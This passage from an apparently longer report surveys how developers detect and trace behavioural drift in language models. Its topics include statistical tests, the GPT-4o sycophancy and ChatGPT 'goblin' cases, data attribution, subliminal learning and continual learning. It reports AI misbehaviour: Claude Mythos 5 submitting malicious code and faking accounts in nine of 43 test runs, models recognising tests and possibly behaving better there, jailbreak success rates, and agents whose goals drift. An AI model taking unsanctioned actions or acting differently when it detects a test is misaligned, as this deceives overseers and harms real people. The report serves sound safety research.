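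The team tried the test on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after removing their safety training by fine-tuning. Even for the Llama models that had changed least, the test detected the difference in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

Another experiment is closer to ordinary drift. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on five groups of standard tasks unrelated to producing toxic text, and toxicity rose. The most toxic model, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less. Developers therefore can't test only the traits they meant to change.

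This test needs a score for the trait, and it can miss a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, such as after a secret trigger phrase. When it raises no alarm, it also doesn't show how large a change it could have missed.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses that last problem. Its test has 30 questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each comes in six wordings. Another 35 questions are plainly harmful requests. Every model answers every question twice, and any difference between the two sets of answers is noise, because both come from the same model. Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time.

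The smallest drop the test could detect varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions when it reasoned before answering, and the test could detect a drop of about 3 percentage points. Without reasoning, or with the less consistent Llama 3.1 8B, the limit was between about 6.5 and 11 points. For harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, so finding no change there would rule out very little. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions improves the test more than finding a better judge.

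To create known amounts of drift, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score with reasoning off was 30 points lower than that of a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. With reasoning on, the same weights scored only about 1 point lower, well within the noise, so a few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift.

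Businesses often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If a developer tests a model only with reasoning on, a customer could expose the drift by changing a setting. Kaplan's models were small and the harmful data was added deliberately, so the effect may be weaker in commercial releases, but testing with reasoning both on and off is an easy precaution.

### How one overall score can hide a change

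In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven dimensions of behaviour into one score. Training on harmful advice lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for one dimension, self-interest, fell by about 18 points. An 18-point fall in one of seven equally weighted dimensions lowers the average by less than 3 points, and small gains in the others can cancel that out. The 18-point figure was a rough estimate from few questions, and with fresh questions the drop was 12 points, which is still too large to ignore.

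Commercial models show a similar pattern. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and then to their successors. Half the prompts were text only, and half combined text with an image. People rated how harmful each answer was without knowing which model wrote it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the older model first.

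| Models compared | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19 → 27 | 9 → 27 | 30 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9 → 19 | 5 → 19 | 12 → 20 |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62 → 55 | 61 → 50 | 63 → 60 |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39 → 34 | 47 → 35 | 31 → 33 |

The overall success rate of attacks on GPT rose by 8 points, but attacks that used an image became three times as successful while text attacks became slightly less so. A developer who tested only text would have concluded that GPT-5 was the safer model.

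The rises do not prove that anything went wrong in training. The newer GPT and Claude models refused far fewer requests outright, which their developers may have wanted, since a model that refuses too much is annoying to use. People testing through a public interface can't tell whether a change was deliberate. The figures may also be unreliable. They come from the paper's detailed table, but its main text gives much lower success rates for the older GPT and Claude models.

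One way to stop gains and losses from cancelling is to count the individual requests on which two versions differ. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, does this with the statistic

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If a new version starts refusing 50 requests that the old one answered and answers 50 that the old one refused, its refusal rate stays the same, but D registers all 100 changes. Someone can then read those 100 cases. The statistic would have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o, though, because a flattering answer and a sober one are both answers. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content as well.

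### Small steps and a fixed reference

Even a well-chosen measurement can miss drift that arrives in small steps. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of harmful answer 1% of the time, and each new version does so 20% more often than the last. The second version's rate is 1.2%. How many answers would a tester need to check to notice the increase?

The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, called the significance level, and to demand an 80% chance of detecting a real change, called the power. The true gap then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed from each version is roughly

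n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.2% between two versions takes about 42,600 answers from each. After ten successive 20% rises, the failure rate is about 6.2% (1% × 1.2¹⁰), and detecting the difference between the latest version and the original takes only about 200 answers from each.

| Releases since the original | Failure rate | Answers needed from each version |
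|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 42,600 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 4,000 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1,200 |
| 10 | 6.2% | 200 |

A developer who collects 4,000 answers per version would have only about a 14% chance of detecting the first rise. By the third release, the chance of detecting the drift would be 80% if the developer compares that version with the original. If the developer always compares with the previous version instead, drift stays hard to detect for much longer. Even the tenth step, from about 5.2% to 6.2%, takes about 7,900 answers per version to detect with an 80% chance. Very frequent updates, such as Cursor's, probably make each step smaller.

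The formula is only approximate when failures are few, and an exact test on the tenth version would need somewhat more than 200 answers. Real tests also need more answers than the formula gives, because answers to similar questions are not independent. In Kaplan's data, the overlap between different wordings of a question made some comparisons up to three times as noisy.

Even with unlimited data, a developer has reason to test every release against a fixed baseline. Suppose the developer uses Richter and colleagues' test with a tolerance of ε. If each release is compared only with the one before it, ten releases in a row can stay within the tolerance while the last ends up as much as 10ε from the original version. Comparing every release with the original version instead keeps the total drift within ε.

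A fixed reference is most useful when the rest of the measurement is fixed too. Ford and colleagues kept their prompts the same but used 17 raters for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. They tried to correct for differences between raters statistically, but part of an apparent change in the models could still come from the change in raters. A new version of an AI judge may also be stricter or more lenient than the last, so Kaplan recommends storing every answer so that the new judge can score the old answers too. If the same judge rates both models, most of its mistakes cancel out, but it will still miss changes it can't detect.

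Live user traffic is a less stable reference than it seems. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during the life of a single model than from one release to the next, although the largest changes came between releases. Users' requests and the system prompts had changed while the model's name stayed the same. Their simulation uses recent conversations, which makes it useful for forecasting but also means that its forecasts alone do not provide a steady baseline over several years.

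Outsiders can get a steadier baseline from WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations identified the better-behaved of two GPT-5 models about 64% of the time. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data, but the same conversations will still be available for testing a model in 2030.

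Test questions become less useful over time because developers may accidentally train on them and people find new uses that the questions don't cover. *RADE* sensibly tests each update on both a permanent set of requests, which reveals slow changes, and a fresh set, which covers new kinds of use.

### When a model recognises a test

All of these comparisons depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. That is less safe to assume when a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called test awareness.

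To measure how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of the sessions in each of six groups of conventional tests. It seems to have recognised most of the conventional tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a specially named file.

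A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily act on that knowledge. In conventional alignment tests, which look for deception and similar faults, the model's written reasoning referred to how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. In a test of mathematics problems, the rate was under 2%, even though the model could identify nearly all of those sessions as tests. Kaplan found no more or less drift on questions that looked more like tests, and cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. Test awareness therefore does not automatically invalidate a result, but testers cannot assume it has the same effect on every version.

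An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows why this matters for comparisons over time. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

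Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI tested them in simulated versions of the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Either better training or better detection of tests could explain the improvement. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which it was, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

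A fixed reference can't settle that disagreement. Using the same judge to compare two versions cancels out the judge's constant bias, but it doesn't correct for the newer version being better at recognising the test. That ability can make a model that has drifted look better than the original. The problem may be especially bad with a permanent test set, because newer models have had more chances to learn what it looks like.

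Counting how often a model mentions a test catches only some of the cases in which it suspects one. Researchers who examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. AISI had already said that spring that growing test awareness called for caution in interpreting its evaluation results.

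Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model believes the situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Good behaviour is harder to interpret because a model that recognises the test might behave well only there, so a release review can find a fault with more confidence than it can rule one out.

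### Whether users get the model that was tested

From outside the company, it is surprisingly hard to establish whether users are getting the version that passed the tests.

*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that six publish safety comparisons between successive versions. But the name customers use to reach a model often stays the same when the model changes. Google's cloud service, for example, offers a name that always points to the latest stable Gemini model.

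*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a wider audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers seven model developers and six companies that host models. It checked their public documents for a complete link between the model tested and the model served. Such a link would identify the exact version tested, let users see which version is answering them, and explain which changes lead to new tests or limit earlier safety claims. None of the 13 provided all of this.

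The same researchers ran four small experiments on live services. Behaviour varied between companies hosting the same model, DeepSeek V3, and between languages within a single service. In one experiment, they repeated the same queries over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness, and behaviour still varied over time. The cause could have been new weights, a different system prompt, an added filter or a change in the hosting software, but the public information was not enough to tell which.

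The audit covers public documents, so it does not show that developers have lost track of their own models. OpenAI evidently knew which version of GPT-4o to restore. The gap mainly affects outside researchers and regulators, who might otherwise notice slow drift that a company had missed or decided to tolerate. They can use a closed model as a fixed reference only while its developer still offers that exact version.

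Even a guarantee of unchanged weights would not ensure that earlier test results still apply, because a new system prompt can also change a model's behavior. OpenAI's first remedy for sycophancy in GPT-4o was a new system prompt. A researcher who tested the model before and just after that change would probably have found it less flattering the second time, even though its weights were the same.

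## Finding the cause and cleaning the training data

A developer who notices that a model has changed still has to find out why. The most detailed public account of such a search is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), about a verbal habit that grew over several releases.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

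With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise, and OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as all other answers. A habit picked up from the internet would probably have been spread more evenly across answers.

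OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. OpenAI believes that reusing the model's answers for training can reinforce such a habit. The reward makes goblins more common, some of the answers containing them become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model produces still more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with the two words. Further checks found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons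 were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

There is strong evidence that the reward contributed to the growth. But OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the reward, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the reward and how much from the recycled answers.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after the personality was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex. The company added a standing instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction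 as banning mention of such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction suppressed the habit but didn't remove it from the weights.

OpenAI had measured the rise in November but did not find the cause until about four months later, when the next model was already in training. Because the weights were frozen and each version was released separately, staff could compare versions and go through stored training data to find the cause, but the habit still reached another version.

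### Traits without a telltale word

At almost every step, OpenAI relied on words that a computer can count. Flattery has no telltale word like "goblin", so it is unclear whether the company would have traced it.

An AI grader can score answers for flattery, and a developer can use those scores to see where flattery is concentrated and which rewards favour it. Someone has to suspect flattery first, and the grader will make more mistakes than a word search. Still, OpenAI could probably have audited the user-rating reward behind the sycophantic GPT-4o in much the same way.

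Cleaning the data would be harder. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied a preference dataset that made a model more sycophantic even though it contained no blatant examples of sycophancy. Only 11 examples, or 0.004% of the data, showed a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was typically pointing out something the model had missed. Training on the same prompts could also produce very different levels of sycophancy. The sycophancy seems to come from many small differences between the chosen and rejected answers, so there is no obvious set of bad examples to delete.

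*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in three collections of people's choices between answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Removing every agreeable answer would therefore train the model to disagree with people who were right.

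### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Researchers have developed methods, known as training data attribution, for finding the examples behind a behaviour. Many of them use gradients. The gradient for an example shows how its error changes with each of the model's weights, and therefore how training on it would move them. If training on example z would move the weights in the same direction as training the model to show behaviour b, then z probably encouraged b. One common score adds up this agreement over several saved stages of training:

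score(z) = Σₖ ∇ℓ(z, θₖ) · ∇ℓ(b, θₖ),

where θₖ is the set of weights at stage k, ℓ is the error, and the dot measures how far the two gradients point the same way.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested such methods on reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced the goblins. He trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so the cause of the behaviour was known. Ten fine-tuning examples introduced the link, and a bonus reward for some early answers strengthened it. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded answers lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random answers instead made no difference.

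The attribution methods identified when the model was learning but did not identify which answers were responsible. About 40% of the answers they selected had received the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Within the period when the model was learning, no method did much better than chance. When Nautiyal scored individual answers instead, the results changed from one run to the next.

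Results are more encouraging for preference training on a fixed dataset. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied a 7-billion-parameter open model that had begun to comply with some harmful requests after preference training. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* traced a similar loss of safety to individual examples in two public preference datasets, many of which used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer.

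However, Nautiyal cites work in which filtering the training data with probes could not remove sycophancy without discarding much of the data.

A model's everyday habits can be just as hard to remove. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tried several ways of attributing behaviours to training documents, including gradients, probes and language-model judges. For most behaviours, none worked better than removing documents at random. Removing the 10% of documents that the methods selected did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

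The same methods did work when the researchers mixed deliberately harmful examples into ordinary data, and a language-model judge worked best. The difference is probably how many examples can produce the behaviour. A harmful habit may come only from a few unusual examples, so deleting them helps. But most of a typical assistant's manner reappeared even when the researchers fine-tuned a model on a narrow subset of the data, so removing any one group of examples leaves many others that can produce it.

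A developer can also keep only the safest examples instead of finding and removing the worst. *Concept Influence* describes filters that score training data against a general concept, such as evil, instead of a single output. In one experiment, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a public set of conversations improved its ability to follow instructions but slightly increased harmful answers. Training on only the safest 5% of the data kept the improvement and gave a much lower evil score. With this method, a developer doesn't have to prove that any particular example caused harm, but still has to name the concept.

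### What data curation can change

Training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce a total error, Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i and wᵢ is how much that example counts. Filtering sets some of the wᵢ to zero, and reweighting raises or lowers them. A developer can choose examples by content, source or date, such as using only text older than a particular model. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own examples, so the developer may have to change the reward instead, as OpenAI did.

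Text about AI deserves particular attention because a model may learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. The LessWrong essay *Where do LLM values come from* describes a case from 2025, when Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to make up information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this effect. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing difficult choices, which made up about 1% of each model's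 training text. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the new model faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

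| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen few examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, while many of the added documents showed an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it. A developer can also add documents without first finding everything harmful on the web.

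The effect also persisted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, versus 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was also better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to correct, so these results don't support a simple rule that stories about dangerous AI make models dangerous.

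Developers would not have to retrain a model from scratch to use this method. When the team added good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% achieved by adding them throughout. However, average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the team had the resources for only one training run per mixture. Their post-training did not include the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading companies use. Adding good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has since applied the approach to 3-billion-parameter models by including the desired character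 in the pretraining data, because later training can erode values added at the end.

The experiment is also relevant to drift because language models wrote the synthetic documents. Model-written text making up 1% of the total was enough to change how a later model behaved. Those documents all pushed in one direction on one subject, so the same amount of ordinary AI-written web pages would presumably have much less effect, but AI-written text makes up far more than 1% of the web.

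### How much of the web AI has written

By mid-2025, AI had written or helped write about 35% of newly published websites, up from almost none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, based this estimate on monthly samples from the Internet Archive. They ran an AI-text detector, Pangram, on the longest paragraph in the oldest saved copy of each page. The study covered only English.

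A pretraining collection also includes older pages, so its overall share of AI text is lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was over a third. That second figure is less certain because, according to the Pew Research Center's description of the method, only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random selection.

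Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) reached a much higher and more recent estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Both this study and Pew's used pages from the Common Crawl archive and an open version of Pangram. Language can't explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Much of the gap probably arises because they excluded very short pages and corrected for the detector's errors, whereas Pew reported the share that the detector flagged. The corrected figure is the better guide to how much AI text a developer would collect.

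The share is also growing faster. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Filtering by source would help. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share of AI text at 11.6% on the web's most central sites, measured by the links between sites, and 27.5% on the least connected. Pew found signs of AI on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A cut-off date in 2022 would remove nearly all AI text, but it would also leave the model without information about the years since.

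A detector could let the developer keep newer pages, though it would miss some AI text. Suppose 24% of pages contain AI text, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human pages. About 3% of the remaining pages would contain AI text. This is three times the share of synthetic documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment, although the pages would be far less uniform than those documents. The detector would also remove harmless AI text, such as a competent translation, and keep an article by a person who had adopted a model's opinions.

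In Dolezal and colleagues' sample of web pages, those that the detector linked to AI scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as the others and were more similar to one another in meaning. A model that learned to imitate them might become more cheerful even if no one had rewarded cheerfulness. The researchers found no significant link between the growth of AI text and factual errors, so a filter for false statements would probably miss this change in tone.

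### Traits hidden in harmless data

Filtering by content works only if the content shows the trait. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. After this training, the student was more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. Other researchers have found the same effect with code and written reasoning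 in place of numbers.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait did not pass between models that started from different weights. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The dot product of that movement with Δ is

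Δ · J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = |J(x)Δ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. The argument does not guarantee that the trait will become noticeable, and it gives no such assurance for a student with different starting weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifted its internal activity in a consistent direction, and that the student learned a similar shift. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. This also helps explain why some traits don't pass on. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift directly to the model did not make it prefer the animal, and subliminal learning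 also failed.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers after training, up from 8.9% before, but the figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt the model had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA.

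That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect without LoRA, by fine-tuning all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the comparison group, typically by about 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, typically by less than 1 point. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so the size of the effect in a leading model is uncertain.

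This transfer is most likely to happen between a developer's own releases. Successive versions often seem to share a base model, and a company may fine-tune the new one on the old one's answers, which closely resembles the experiment. Text from a rival's model carries less of this risk but is not entirely safe. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can hold many more clues than numbers.

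The form of the training data also affects what a student model learns from its teacher. Some developers train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain much more information than the words the teacher chose. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used this method to pass a learned prediction skill to a 35-billion-parameter model through unrelated lists of words. Training on the chosen words alone did not pass on the skill.

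A developer can reduce the risk by using a teacher with a different base model, or by training on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. Either change may make the student less capable, and the developer would still need to test the finished model for the teacher's traits. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that research on subliminal learning has concentrated on a single step from teacher to student, so these tests would have to cover more than one generation. When Roe and colleagues trained chains of models on ordinary samples of each other's output, most visible traits faded or held steady, but nobody has established whether hidden traits do the same.

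## What is harder and easier to catch when a model learns in use

OpenAI took about four months to trace the goblins to their source, during which each affected model's weights stayed the same. If ChatGPT had been learning from its users, the model would have kept changing during the search. But that learning might also have left a record of many small updates, which could have made the fault easier to trace and undo.

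### How test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. CodeBot's weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. It passes its tests and begins learning from users.

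Some of those users are security researchers, who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. After six months of their conversations, CodeBot has learned more about exploiting software than it had when the evaluators tested it.

CodeBot also becomes less firm in its refusals. When it refuses a request, some users explain that they are testing their own company's defences. This is usually true, so a model that learns from user satisfaction learns to give way sooner. A criminal who tells the same story will be just as pleased with the answer, so nothing in the feedback shows that answering was a mistake.

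CodeBot may learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and to be more careful when it sees them. Testing it more often could make this worse, because it learns from every conversation, including the tests. A developer can avoid that by testing a copy with learning switched off.

If the developer has kept the released version of CodeBot, it can still serve as a fixed reference, so drift is not especially hard to notice. It is harder to notice in time, because each update takes effect at once and the next one builds on it, so both deadlines for catching drift can pass before anyone runs a test. The cause is also harder to establish, since harmful advice could come from the original training, later learning, or a combination of the two.

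The Initiative proposes a drift bound, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger new tests if it moved too far. It also proposes keeping the parts of a model that hold its safety training separate from the parts that learn. In current models the same weights do both, so new learning can overwrite the safety training. Researchers might also check after each batch of updates that the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, which could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but the tools for this don't exist yet.

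### How a model's goals could change

CodeBot becomes more willing to help, but its goals are still roughly what its developer intended. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post in their LessWrong series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues describe three ways a model's goals might change too.

First, developers lose control over what the model learns from. In ordinary post-training, a company chooses the tasks and can remove any that teach bad behavior. An agent that learns at work learns whatever its job rewards. People change this way too. Billing by the hour may make them less honest about their time, and selling for a living may make them more manipulative.

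An agent might also revise its goals by thinking about them. If an agent trained to be helpful, honest and harmless meets a case where these aims conflict, it could settle the conflict by ranking one above the others. An ordinary chatbot loses this reasoning when the session ends, but an agent that learns can keep the conclusion and apply it everywhere. Subramani and colleagues expect some agents to go further and treat several values as special cases of one simpler value, much as utilitarians do with everyday morality. That might lead an agent to care more about animals, or to decide that killing people is an acceptable way to end suffering.

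Finally, copies of a model that share a memory or exchange weight updates could pass a new goal to each other without a training run in between.

Goal change through reflection is the most speculative of the three. It is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how often it happens. A later post in the series, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, calls for experiments on realistic goal changes, such as giving a model two conflicting goals and watching how it resolves them. The post also presents it as a serious possibility that agents will reflect only on their methods, or that good initial training will keep their goals stable.

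With continual learning, safety training no longer comes last, because the model goes on to learn from its users. Removing dangerous information from the pretraining data also achieves less, because the model can pick it up later. A malicious user could supply it piece by piece, which is harder to spot than a suspicious dataset uploaded all at once.

A changed goal could be very hard to notice, because the agent might still do its usual work well. Monitors would have a better chance of noticing it if they could read the agent's reasoning and memories. The developer could correct it by giving the model a little training in its intended character every day before returning it to service. Safety training would then be the last step again, until the model started learning from users. Subramani and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that companies will offer the public agents whose updates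 are both unlimited and unreadable. They do expect open-source developers to release agents without such limits.

### What further training does to safety

Most experiments on how new learning affects safety use one-off fine-tuning. Researchers train a model on a fixed dataset and test it before and after. This is only a stand-in for continual learning, in which data keeps arriving and the model's own answers influence what data comes next.

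In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions chosen to show the effect, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The broad misalignment depended heavily on the code's apparent purpose. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it largely disappeared when the same flawed code appeared in training as material for a security course. So CodeBot's security researchers might do less damage than their subject matter suggests, if CodeBot also learns from their explanations.

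Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) before misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill.

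That helps a developer who is preparing a new version and can pick an earlier checkpoint. A model that learns indefinitely has no obvious stopping point, so its developer would have to keep testing to know when to pause. But a changing stream of tasks might prevent the overtraining that seems to cause the problem, and the experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

Mixed data may not be a safeguard either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it. A model that learns from many kinds of users could receive bad examples spread over many subjects in the same way.

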